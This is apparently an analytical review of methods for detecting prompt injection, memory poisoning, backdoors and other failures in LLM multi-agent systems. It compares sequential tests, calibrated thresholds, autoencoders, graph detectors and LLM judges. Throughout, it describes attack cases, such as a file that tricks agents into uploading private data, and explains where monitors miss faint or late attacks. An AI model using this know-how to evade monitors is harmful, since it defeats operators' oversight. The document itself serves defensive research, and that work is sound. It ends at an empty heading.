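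These figures assume that a compromised agent stays compromised and keeps sending threats. With h = 7, CUSUM needs at least three messages to raise an alarm, even if they are as suspicious as possible, so it would miss an attack that consisted of a single transfer order. Faint attacks also take longer to detect, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes for changes in general. An attacker who reworded messages so that each added half as much evidence would roughly double the delay. To judge a delay measured in messages, we also need to convert it into time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a delay of 60 samples, which is two months if samples arrive daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second.

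With several agents, the operator must choose between one total for the whole log and one total per agent. In the travel planner's table, a harmless message lowers the total by 1.39 on average. If one of five agents is compromised and all five send equally many messages, a shared total falls by 0.78 per message on average and rarely gets far from zero. It would rise steadily only if at least three of the five were compromised. Separate totals avoid this dilution, but each can raise a false alarm, and the evidence has to build up from zero again when the attack moves from the Research agent to the Vendor agent.

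*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM for networks of agents whose threshold adjusts until the long-run share of steps with an alarm equals a chosen level. The paper only sketches the proof, which seems to contain an error. The printed rule raises the threshold after each step without an alarm and lowers it slightly after an alarm, which in ordinary use would drive the alarm rate towards zero.

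*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to running LLM agents. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the measurements for the next step. The monitor subtracts an allowance from the size of the prediction error and adds the result to a running total. It keeps separate totals for the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about that text, and the tool-use record, and bases its alerts on the highest total. When nine or more steps followed the start of a failure, the monitor detected 40 percentage points more failures than a detector that judged each step separately. When at most three steps followed, the difference was only 9 points. In a collection of failed runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure, and the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in the collection.

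### E-values and e-valuator

The average time to a false alarm is a suitable measure for a monitor on an endless stream. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) equates an average of 100 steps with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. But most operators of LLM multi-agent systems would rather limit the share of benign runs with a false alarm. CUSUM can be set up to do this. If false alarms come at a steady rate, limiting them to 5% of benign 100-message runs requires an average of about 1,950 messages between false alarms, or a threshold of h = 7.6. However, this calculation depends on the length of the run, which isn't known in advance.

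Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for monitoring because they are designed to be run once, and a monitor tests the data after every step. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeatedly applied a z-test, a standard significance test, to streams in which nothing had changed. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while a test based on e-values did so on 3%.

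An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. It is like the money left after a series of fair bets that started with $1. Suppose a text pattern matches 10% of benign messages, whatever came before them, and someone who suspects an attack bets on a match each time. A match multiplies the money by 3.57, and a message without a match multiplies it by 0.714. If the run is benign, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.57 + 0.9 × 0.714 = 1, so the bettor can't expect a profit. But three matches in a row turn $1 into about $46.

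If the bets are fair, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). A monitor that alerts at $20 therefore raises a false alarm in at most 5% of benign runs, no matter how long they last or how often it checks.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses bets of this form. Its monitor learns from past runs which combinations of simple conditions to bet on. One combination might be that an agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. On a coding benchmark, the monitor stopped 13.64% of the runs it should have left alone and saved 34% of the tokens.

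Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, start from a verifier, which is any model that scores a run after each step. Their hypothesis that "nothing is wrong" is that the run will end in a correct answer, so a false alarm means flagging a run that would have succeeded. The money after each step is

M = probability of the scores so far if the run fails / probability of the same scores if it succeeds.

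This is again the likelihood ratio, but for the whole history of scores. In failing runs, the logarithm of M grows faster on average than it would with any other fair bet.

These probabilities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them from labelled runs, which they split in two. On one half, they train a simple classifier for each step to predict success from the scores so far, and they use Bayes' rule to turn its prediction into M. An estimated ratio is no longer an exactly fair bet, so Ville's limit may not hold. They therefore use the other half to set the threshold. They record the highest M that each successful run reached and choose a threshold that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs will exceed.

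This requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, that is 59 runs, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alert.

The classifiers help detect failures that begin late. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the nine messages in the CUSUM example gives only 1.2, far below the 20 needed for an alert, because the four clean messages at the start lower the product. A classifier for step 9 uses all nine scores and can learn that runs with this pattern tend to fail, if the labelled runs include enough of them.

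Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. It kept within the chosen false-alarm limit on all six. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, they compared it with other rules at a limit of 40%:

| Rule | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
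|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw verifier score, no calibration | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier score, calibrated on run maxima | 36% | 12% |
| Estimated M with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |

A limit of 40% is far too loose for most alerting. The verifiers were also weak, and better ones should catch more at the same limit. Still, the table shows that alerting on a detector's raw score can push the false alarm rate well above the limit. Recalibrating the score to equal the true probability of success doesn't fix this. Sadhuka and colleagues give an invented example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the rest have a 50% chance. A rule that flags every run with a chance below 1% then flags about half of all successful runs.

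An operator should combine e-values from several agents by averaging them. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is still an e-value, while a product is one only if they are independent, and agents that read each other's messages are not independent. With five agents and a threshold of $20, a single compromised agent must reach $100 if the others are near zero. At the travel planner's 1.67 of evidence per threat message, this takes about one extra message. Each agent's bets must also be fair given everything in the shared log, including what the other agents wrote.

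### CRC Monitor

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether a monitor needs the history of scores. Their CRC Monitor raises an alert as soon as the latest safety score falls below a fixed threshold. A low safety score corresponds to a high suspicion score. The only statistical step is choosing the threshold, which they do with a method called conformal risk control (CRC).

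Take n labelled safe runs. For any candidate threshold, count the k runs in which the score falls below it at some step. The obvious estimate of the false-alarm rate is k/n, but in a small sample this may be low by chance, especially as one is searching for a threshold that makes it low. Conformal risk control instead picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

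The correction treats the next safe run as a false alarm. With 100 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may produce at most four false alarms in the sample, instead of five. With fewer than 19 safe runs, no threshold meets this limit. The correction shrinks as the sample grows.

The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to stay within the limit on average over all the samples one might have drawn, but it can be higher for any one sample. With 100 independent safe runs per sample and four false alarms allowed, the true rate would exceed 5% for about 44% of samples. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, UCB, which keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen confidence, as e-valuator does. Requiring 95% confidence can reduce the number of false alarms allowed in 100 runs from four to one, and the monitor then catches fewer threats.

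Schirmer and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems solved by two models of very different ability, and on two collections of harmful exchanges with LLMs. CRC Monitor met its average guarantee in every setting. A version of e-valuator using the 1/α threshold exceeded its limit in two settings. Most of the results were published as charts, but *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The last two columns show how far through the text the correct alerts came on average.

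| Task | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | CRC Monitor's alert | E-valuator's alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful single replies (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simpler rule, CRC Monitor, did about as well on three of the four tasks but caught far fewer of the harmful conversations. Its alerts on conversations came earlier on average, but this is weak evidence that it detects harm faster. Each average covers only the cases that the monitor caught, and CRC Monitor may have missed the conversations that became harmful late. The timing is also measured from the start of the text, not from the start of the harm, so it isn't a detection delay.

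The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. On the Mistral problems, with a limit of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions using a purpose-built verifier, and about half using the model's own confidence in its words. An operator with a limited budget would probably gain more from a better detector than from a better alarm rule.

CRC Monitor can limit misses instead of false alarms by calibrating on unsafe runs. Schirmer and colleagues write that e-valuator can't do this, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses would allow it. Neither method limits both errors at once or controls precision. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs a day with 10 compromised, a 5% limit on the false alarm rate would still allow about 500 false alarms a day.

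### Assumptions that a multi-agent system strains

All of these experiments used single models or single agents. The guarantees require that benign runs in deployment resemble the benign runs used for calibration, and groups of agents can break this requirement in several ways.

CRC Monitor assumes that runs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the calibration runs together with the next run would not change any probabilities. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. But agents with a shared memory can violate the assumption because they carry material from one run to the next. For example, a note saved on Monday can raise the scores of every run on Tuesday. Gao notes that exchangeability is not enough for the high-confidence guarantees, which require independent calibration runs. Fifty-nine runs of similar requests from one client, all drawing on the same memory, contain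 much less information than 59 unrelated runs.

Longer runs also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose an operator calibrates a threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on runs of 100 messages, and the Planner agent then starts delegating more work, so that runs grow to 200 messages. If the errors are independent, the rate rises to 9.75%, even though no individual message is more suspicious. Ville's inequality would still bound the rate if the bets were exactly fair, but a threshold calibrated on run maxima has no guarantee for runs longer than those used to calibrate it.

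Even a carefully calibrated monitor can exceed its target false-alarm rate on new tasks. Gao calibrated monitors on 100 benign cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. On different tasks from the same benchmark, with the same agent, the main monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20% of benign cases. For the monitor at 18.7%, the probability of so many false alarms by chance was below 0.2%. A monitor's overall rate can also be much lower than its rate on some types of task. At the 5% setting, one of Gao's monitors had a false-alarm rate of 2.67% overall but 14.29% on tasks that involved the messaging service Slack.

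The behaviour of the agents must also stay stable. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents that ran on one language model, Qwen2.5 7B, and moved it to agents on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks and tools. The monitor then raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failing runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked the two correctly 88.5% of the time. Changing a tool may have similar effects, as may updating an LLM judge, even if the agents stay the same.

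Agents that learn from each other change without anyone updating them. In simulations in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), a monitor with a fixed baseline flagged this learning as a fault, while one that kept adapting its baseline could miss an agent that slowly turned hostile.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that operators may need to suspend the old guarantee after a detected change and recalibrate. With a 5% limit, recalibrating requires at least 59 new independent, checked benign runs; with a 1% limit, it requires at least 299. A team that edits its agents' prompts every week might need a new set of runs every week.

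## Experiments with detectors that score a whole run

A detector trained on normal runs depends on the agents staying the same, just as much as a calibrated threshold does. Solomon and colleagues trained their detectors only on normal logs. They tested them on five kinds of failure, compared them with several rival methods, and evaluated them after changes to the agents.

### Rebuilding a normal run

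Their monitor calculates 35 numbers from the log for each agent's turn at the task, including how long the agent took, how many tokens (word fragments) it used, how often its tools failed and how often it repeated an action. It also converts each text from an agent's language model into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Each of the two kinds of data has its own autoencoder. Both autoencoders are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, so they can process runs of different lengths. The first half of each network compresses the run into a short list of numbers, and the second half tries to rebuild the original data from that list. Suppose an agent usually finishes in 20 seconds in the benign training runs, and an attack keeps it busy for 200. The network will probably rebuild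 a figure much closer to 20. The suspicion score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt data.

The combined detector joins the two short lists and trains a third, simpler autoencoder to rebuild the joined list. In principle, it can detect a mismatch between what the agents wrote and how they behaved, even if neither is unusual by itself.

Solomon and colleagues used labelled failures only to set the detector's threshold. They chose the value with the highest F1 on a validation set of 200 logs, half of them failures, so the threshold suits a deployment in which half of all runs fail. An operator facing a new kind of attack would not have 100 examples of it for tuning the threshold.

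### The tests

The experiments used seven applications, five built on the CrewAI framework and two on LangGraph. Each had three or five agents. Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 benign runs for each application. Each test set contained 100 benign runs and 100 with a failure. The agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o mini.

A trip planner received three kinds of direct prompt injection. One added false information to the client's request. Another made agents write in a format the software couldn't read, so they kept retrying. The third was a backdoor, an instruction that took effect only for an agent with a certain name. An application that writes Instagram posts encountered the web server with endless deceptive links. A team of agents that analyses house inspections used a poisoned database.

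For hallucination and bias, the researchers built two question-answering applications where they could check the agents' answers against known correct ones. They left out runs in which an answer was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, which probably made hallucinations easier to detect than in practice.

The table gives recall and then FPR for the combined detector and two of the detectors it was compared with. The LLM judge was GPT-4o, which read each agent's input and output. LogBERT is an older detector that learns the usual order of events in a log.

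| Failure | Combined detector | LLM judge | LogBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.646 / 0.116 | 0.212 / 0.064 | 0.422 / 0.410 |
| Bias | 0.654 / 0.326 | 0.926 / 0.112 | 0.886 / 0.870 |
| Direct prompt injection (average of three) | 0.842 / 0.238 | 0.903 / 0.492 | 0.868 / 0.724 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 0.942 / 0.060 | 0.966 / 0.872 | 0.970 / 0.052 |
| Memory poisoning | 0.608 / 0.654 | 0.890 / 0.296 | 0.864 / 0.396 |

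With the three direct injections counted separately, the combined detector averaged a recall of 0.768 and an FPR of 0.267, while the LLM judge averaged a recall of 0.815 and an FPR of 0.403. The judge caught slightly more failures but raised about 50% more false alarms.

These averages combine very different results for different types of attack. For indirect prompt injection, the combined detector had a recall of 0.942 and an FPR of 0.060, so an alert raised the odds that a run was an attack by a factor of almost 16. If 1% of runs were attacks, about one alert in seven would be real. For memory poisoning, recall was lower than FPR, so a run that triggered an alert was slightly less likely to be an attack than a run picked at random.

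False alarms occur on benign runs, which contain no attack, so memory poisoning doesn't cause them. Differences in FPR between rows reflect the applications and their thresholds. All three direct injections had an FPR of 0.238 because they shared the trip planner's benign runs, while each of the other failures had its own application. The experiment therefore can't separate how hard a failure is to detect from how varied its application's normal behaviour is.

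The test sets are also small. With 100 benign runs, an FPR near 0.25 is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction. Solomon and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds, but that measures the variation from training, not from the choice of test runs.

### Loud attacks and quiet ones

The detector did well on indirect prompt injection in large part because the attack in these tests had the agent follow one deceptive link after another. That takes longer and uses more tokens, and the execution data alone gave a recall of 0.972 and an FPR of 0.086. The poisoned hotel guide in the travel planner example is also an indirect prompt injection, but copying one false sentence about prepayment takes hardly any extra time, so these tests give no reason to expect the detector to catch it 94% of the time.

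The three direct injections can be compared more fairly because they share an application, a threshold and a set of benign runs. The combined detector caught every attack that made agents retry, 88% of those that planted false information and 64% of the backdoors. With execution data alone, recall was 100% for the retry attacks and 57.8% for the backdoors, and the false positive rate was 40% for all three types.

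Memory poisoning was also hard to detect from the execution data, which gave a recall of 0.800 but a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.754, making it nearly useless. The poisoned database changed what the agents wrote but apparently not how they worked. The text data did much better, with a recall of 0.712 and an FPR of 0.282. Combining the two kinds of data produced a worse detector than using the text alone.

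In a later experiment, Solomon and colleagues fed both kinds of data into one autoencoder instead of joining the summaries of two. On memory poisoning, recall rose to 0.818 and FPR fell to 0.380. Averaged over the same seven tests, this version had a recall of 0.820 and an FPR of 0.233, both better than the main detector's. But it was worse at detecting bias, and its FPR on hallucination nearly tripled, to 0.328. An operator would need labelled failures from their own application to choose between the two versions.

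### LLM judges and LogBERT

The LLM judge's readiness to raise an alert varied widely between applications, even with the same instructions. On one, it missed 79% of hallucinations and seldom raised a false alarm. On the Instagram application, it caught 97% of the attacks but also flagged 87% of benign runs, so its alerts there barely distinguished attacks from benign runs.

This may be partly because the judge examined each agent separately. The Instagram application has five agents. If one suspicious agent is enough to flag a run and errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of about 34% per agent would produce a rate of 87% per run. The judge also answered only "Anomaly" or "Benign" without giving a score, so the operator has no threshold to raise. To reduce false alarms, the operator can only reword the instructions or change the model.

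Changing the model had mixed effects. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, recall on hallucination doubled to 0.418 and the FPR fell slightly, but the FPR on bias rose from 0.112 to 0.240. The framework mattered at least as much. The judge flagged nearly half of the trip planner's benign runs on CrewAI, but only 8% to 10% on a version adapted for LangGraph, where it caught at least 92% of each kind of attack. The combined detector did better than the judge on CrewAI but worse on LangGraph, where its FPR was 0.380.

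LogBERT hides some of the events in a log and predicts them from the rest. It did slightly better than the combined detector on the web server attack, which disrupts the order of events. The attacks on LangGraph left that order largely unchanged, and LogBERT flagged every run of a story-writing application, benign or not, and 98% of the benign runs of the trip planner.

When a detector's scores are uninformative, tuning for F1 is likely to make it flag every run. LogBERT's F1 on the story-writing application was 0.667, exactly what flagging every run would give. In its hallucination results on CrewAI, the FPR averaged 0.410 over five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.520, which implies that roughly two of the five trained versions flagged nearly every benign run and the others almost none.

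### One new tool

Solomon and colleagues then changed the CrewAI trip planner without retraining the detector. In one test, they reworded one agent's description but kept its meaning. In the other, they gave the agents a tool for checking the weather.

| | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.950 | 0.250 |
| Reworded description | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| New weather tool | 1.000 | 0.890 |

The rewording added two false alarms per 100 benign runs, which could easily be chance, and the weather tool added 64. The published precision for the weather-tool test, 0.502, doesn't fit the other figures. With perfect recall and an 89% false positive rate on a balanced set, it should be about 0.53. The perfect recall means little, because a detector that flags 89% of harmless runs will catch most attacks without recognising anything about them.

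An autoencoder measures how unfamiliar a run is, so it can flag a harmless run because an agent checked the weather for the first time. In a deployment of 10,000 runs a day, a routine update that added such a tool would cause about 8,900 false alarms by the next morning. This test covers one tool in one application, and other tools might cause fewer false alarms, but teams often add tools to their agents.

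Retraining takes about 5 minutes on a GPU or 1.1 hours on a CPU, but collecting the data may take much longer. The original detector was trained on up to 2,000 benign runs, and resetting its threshold in the same way would take another 200 labelled runs, half of them failures of the updated system. Until the detector is retrained and its threshold reset, the operator has to either accept many false alarms or turn the monitor off.

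### What "real time" means

Solomon and colleagues describe their detection as real-time. The combined detector took an average of 0.057 seconds to reach a decision, compared with 8.448 seconds for the fastest LLM-based method. With ten agents, the combined detector took 0.157 seconds.

These figures measure how long it takes to score a complete log. Every test used complete logs, so none raised an alert before the run ended. In the travel planner example, the alert would arrive a fraction of a second after the last agent finished, when the bank transfer had already gone. Once the run is over, it rarely matters whether scoring takes a twentieth of a second or eight seconds, although the LLM's fees may matter.

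The detector could probably score unfinished runs. Each agent's execution data is complete when that agent finishes, so the monitor could calculate a score after the Research agent's turn and again after the Vendor agent's. But the threshold came from whole runs, and the error on a partial run may be larger or smaller than on a whole one. Each extra check would also add a chance of a false alarm.

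### Runs as graphs

A log lists events in order, which makes it hard to see which later steps relied on a poisoned one. Some detectors therefore turn the run into a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents agents and tools as points, and messages and tool calls as arrows. Its monitor, which is unrelated to Gosmar and Dahl's, checks each point and arrow with LLM judges and compares the route through the graph with a library of known attack routes. When a route matches, the monitor repeats the other checks with a lower threshold. If these still find nothing, a person decides.

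In He and colleagues' email assistant, an attack can take the same route as ordinary work. An attacker sends an email asking the assistant to reply and to forward a link to someone else. The email passes from the classifying agent to the replying agent and then to the sending tool, as does every harmless email that deserves an automatic reply. An alert based on the route alone would fire on those harmless emails too, so the decision depends on the LLM judges and their error rates. The researchers also considered treating every unexpected route as an attack, but rejected the idea because it would cause too many false alarms.

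In their other case study, a file contained a claim that Microsoft's Magentic-One agents could read it only by running it as a program, along with a forged conversation in which the user seemed to give permission. The agents ran it and uploaded a private file to an outside server. He et al. report that their monitor detected the attacks in both systems, but they give no recall or FPR, so it is unclear how often the monitor would miss attacks or flag harmless runs.

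*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates. The method represents each run as a graph in which each point is a step and the arrows show order, delegation and the flow of data. Two neural networks summarise the graph, one from what each step was and the other from how the steps connect. In training, the networks learn to tell benign graphs from copies with one fault, such as a missing handover between agents or a retry that goes on too long. The method then sorts the benign runs into 150 typical patterns, and a new run's suspicion score is its distance from the nearest pattern.

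Setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks. Zhang and colleagues set it so that just under 1% of benign training runs would exceed it, and 5 of 562 new benign runs did, an FPR of 0.89%. At that setting, the detector caught all 311 failures in two collections and 83% of the 497 in a third, for an overall recall of 89%. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs a day with 10 attacks, these rates would give about 9 real alerts and 89 false ones, a precision of 9%, which is more than 30 times that of the detector in the original calculation.

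This comparison has a serious problem. The benign runs all came from one source and the failures from three others, so a detector could score well by recognising where a run came from. Zhang and colleagues chose independent collections to avoid tailoring the test to their method, and they say they removed the text and hid differences in length for the competing graph-based detectors, but other differences between sources may remain. The 100% recall on 17 kinds of failure, including hallucination and bad planning, would be remarkable if the detector had recognised the failures themselves. However, the weather tool showed how readily a detector trained on normal runs flags harmless runs that merely look different. Testing *Skynet*'s detector on benign runs from the same sources as the failures would show whether it recognises failures or only their sources.

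Recall was lower for indirect prompt injection (74%) and for failures that arose within the agents (76%). Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs look the most like benign ones. The figures also vary between training runs. The full detector's overall recall was 89% in this experiment and 95% in a separate one on the same data.

*Skynet*'s detector can also score a run after each step, and scoring took about 0.1 seconds on average at step 20. Zhang and colleagues measured only the speed of this mode. They didn't report how many failures it catches before the run ends, or how many benign runs trigger an alert at some point.

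*AgentTether* (2026) describes another graph-based detector, which builds its graph after the run and ranks the steps from most to least suspicious. The ranking helps with repairs, but the detector gives no alert and so has no false-alarm rate. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a graph-based detector of faulty actions did over 5% better on average than classifiers that read the text, and that LLM judges did consistently badly. *TrajAD* (2026) uses no graph. It describes a small language model fine-tuned to check the record periodically during the run and halt the agent before the next step if it finds something wrong.

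### Newer agents

The results changed a lot even between the two models that Solomon and colleagues monitored, GPT-4o mini from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025. When the agents ran on o3-mini instead of GPT-4o mini, the combined detector's FPR rose from 0.116 to 0.380 on the hallucination application and fell from 0.654 to 0.352 on the house inspection application. Solomon and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's shorter logs gave the detector less text to analyze, which may explain the increase but not the decrease.

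*Skynet* doesn't fill this gap, since its benign runs come from a collection published in 2024 and involve household, science and shopping tasks designed for single agents. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, had agents solve 200 virtual escape rooms using five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Each puzzle has a known solution, so a program can label every action as right or wrong without a human or an LLM judge. The puzzles can also be rerun with new models.

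The agents solved 48% of the rooms with Claude Opus 4.8 and 24% with GPT-5.4. The rooms are meant to be hard, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary work, but they suggest that a test set in which half the runs fail is less unrealistic for mistakes than for attacks. Labels for whole runs would also hide some of the mistakes, because 8% to 30% of the wrong actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve.

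Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors, including graph-based ones and LLM judges, on 17,180 single actions, about 20% of them wrong. The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples of failures, which gave an advantage about 1.5 times as large as in earlier tests on ordinary tabular data. This puts detectors that learn only from normal runs at a disadvantage. Errors that made the task fail and errors that led to later ones were among the hardest to detect, though an operator would most want to catch them.

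Performance also varied with the model behind the agents, and the models made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 failed 34% of its planning steps, and DeepSeek-R1 failed none. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 54% of the steps in which it had to pick out a clue from distracting material, compared with under 2% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-R1 failed those steps by replying in an invalid format, not by misreading clues. A team that replaced one model with the other would probably need new labelled failures as well as new benign runs, because the monitor would have different failures to detect.

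## Experiments with detectors that score each message or action

A detector that scores each message can raise an alert while the agents are still working, but it has much less evidence than one that reads the whole run. Gosmar and Dahl tested this approach in the November 2026 version of their paper. They had a language model, Grok 4.7, write 500 attacks and 500 benign messages from guidelines, so each message came with a label. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100; one agreed with the attack-or-benign label on 98 messages and the other on 99.

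The attacks were 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to leak data, 100 hallucinations, 50 cases of tool misuse and 50 identity attacks. The benign half included itinerary changes, authorised data exports and discussions of security problems.

### Two judges at the same thresholds

Gosmar and Dahl gave the same instructions and thresholds to two open models small enough to run on a laptop.

| LLM judge | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recall | FPR |
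|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 | 0.838 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 | 0.434 | 0.022 |

Qwen3 raised a fifth as many false alarms as Gemma 4 but missed more than half of the attacks. Gemma 4 has the higher F1 score (0.859 against 0.596), but half of the messages in this set are attacks. If only 1% were attacks, about 7% of Gemma 4's alerts and 17% of Qwen3's would be correct. Gemma 4 would then be the better choice only if a miss were at least as bad as 23 false alarms.

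Gemma 4 caught all of the data leaks and 47 of the 50 tool misuses, but only 160 of the 200 injections and 68 of the 100 hallucinations. It had to recognise false statements without looking anything up. It caught every attack classed as easy under the guidelines, but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. It was worse at naming the type of attack than at detecting one.

Scoring the messages again with Gemma 4 would not have helped. A second run with the same settings, which minimize randomness, gave each of the 1,000 messages the same score as the first.

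### What calibration changed

Qwen3's low recall could mean that it didn't recognise the attacks, or only that it gave them lower scores than Gemma 4 did. To distinguish these explanations, Gosmar and Dahl adjusted the thresholds on half of the messages and tested them on the other half, keeping all messages from a conversation in the same half.

To adjust all the thresholds at once, Gosmar and Dahl divided each of a message's five risk scores by its default threshold and used the largest result as the combined score. Suppose Qwen3 rates a message 0.42 for prompt injection and close to zero for everything else. The default threshold for injection is 0.70, so the combined score is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. With the default thresholds, a message needs a combined score of at least 1 to raise an alert, so this message would not raise one.

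They then found the cutoff with the highest F1 on the first half, which was 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.43 for Gemma 4. The Qwen3 cutoff is the same as lowering the injection threshold from 0.70 to 0.42 and the others from 0.50 to 0.30. They applied both cutoffs unchanged to the second half, which contained 267 attacks and 244 benign messages.

| LLM judge and cutoff | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recall | FPR |
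|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, default (1) | 106 | 4 | 0.397 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3, calibrated (0.60) | 184 | 10 | 0.689 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4, default (1) | 227 | 24 | 0.850 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 4, calibrated (0.43) | 239 | 34 | 0.895 | 0.139 |

After calibration, Qwen3 caught 78 more attacks and raised six more false alarms. It had evidently scored many of the attacks just below the default thresholds. Comparing the models only at those thresholds would have greatly underrated Qwen3, because calibration shrank the F1 gap between the two models from 0.31 to 0.09. Gemma 4 still had higher precision at almost every level of recall.

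The same procedure did little for Gemma 4, which caught 12 more attacks and raised 10 more false alarms. The additional messages flagged at the lower cutoff had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, compared with about 12 for Qwen3. If 1% of messages were attacks, the lower cutoff would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least as bad as about 90 false alarms for Gemma 4, or about eight for Qwen3. Tuning for F1 on a balanced set favored lowering the cutoff for both models.

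Six extra false alarms is a small number to rely on, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3's new FPR is 0.020 to 0.068. Both halves also came from the same generator and guidelines. An operator's traffic could need a different cutoff, so Gosmar and Dahl recommend calibrating each model on benign and hostile messages from the deployment.

This analysis is easy to repeat if the monitor saves its scores. The monitor in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, does this, so researchers can try other thresholds afterwards. It uses GPT-5 Nano to score each message and tool call from 0 to 1, without access to earlier ones, and by default blocks anything that scores 0.5 or above. However, the tests give the monitor specific grounds for blocking each type of attack, and an operator rarely knows which attack to expect.

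### Adding rules to a judge

On the same messages, Gosmar and Dahl's four text patterns alone caught 130 attacks, all easy, and raised 50 false alarms. Their behavioural check on senders caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. The table shows the results of combining these components with each judge in different ways.

| When the monitor alerts | Gemma 4: caught / false alarms | Qwen3: caught / false alarms |
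|---|---|---|
| The judge flags the message | 419 / 57 | 217 / 11 |
| Any component flags it (OR) | 419 / 84 | 276 / 58 |
| Patterns and judge both flag it (AND) | 130 / 23 | 99 / 3 |
| At least two of the three components flag it (majority) | 158 / 23 | 99 / 3 |
| The judge or one of two selected patterns flags it (cascade) | 419 / 57 | 232 / 23 |

The AND row shows why OR failed with Gemma 4. Gemma 4 had already caught all 130 attacks that matched a pattern, so the patterns caught no new ones. The patterns also raised 50 false alarms. Gemma 4 had already raised 23 of these, and OR added the other 27. The behavioural check made no difference because Gemma 4 had already caught the 28 attacks that the check caught.

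On its own, Qwen3 missed 31 of the attacks that matched a pattern and all 28 that the behavioural check caught. The OR combination added these 59 detections, but it also added 47 false alarms. Calibration worked much better. Calibrated Qwen3 had a recall of 0.689 and an FPR of 0.041 on the second half of the messages, while the OR combination had a recall of 0.552 and an FPR of 0.116 on the full set. If a judge misses too many attacks, lowering its threshold is probably a better first step than adding other detectors.

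Requiring all components, or a majority of them, to flag an attack removed false alarms but lost most of the detections. These voting rules can work only if the components tend to catch the same attacks, and the patterns caught none of the medium or hard attacks.

The cascade lets two of the patterns raise an alert by themselves and leaves every other message to the judge. One pattern matches requests to enable a "developer mode" or bypass safety, and the other matches the names of sensitive files. Gosmar and Dahl chose both patterns by their wording, before counting any results. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the cascade gave the same verdicts as the judge alone and avoided 89 of the 1,000 calls to it. However, at least 12 of those 89 messages were harmless, because with Qwen3 as the judge, the cascade raised 12 more false alarms than Qwen3 alone. The cascade would avoid fewer calls in ordinary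 traffic, where few messages would contain these phrases.

Besides raising fewer false alarms, the patterns might catch more attacks in ordinary traffic, because Gosmar and Dahl's difficulty levels largely corresponded to whether an attack contained wording that the patterns match. The judges may have had an unfair advantage, because an LLM may classify messages written by another LLM more easily than messages written by people.

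### Repeated questions

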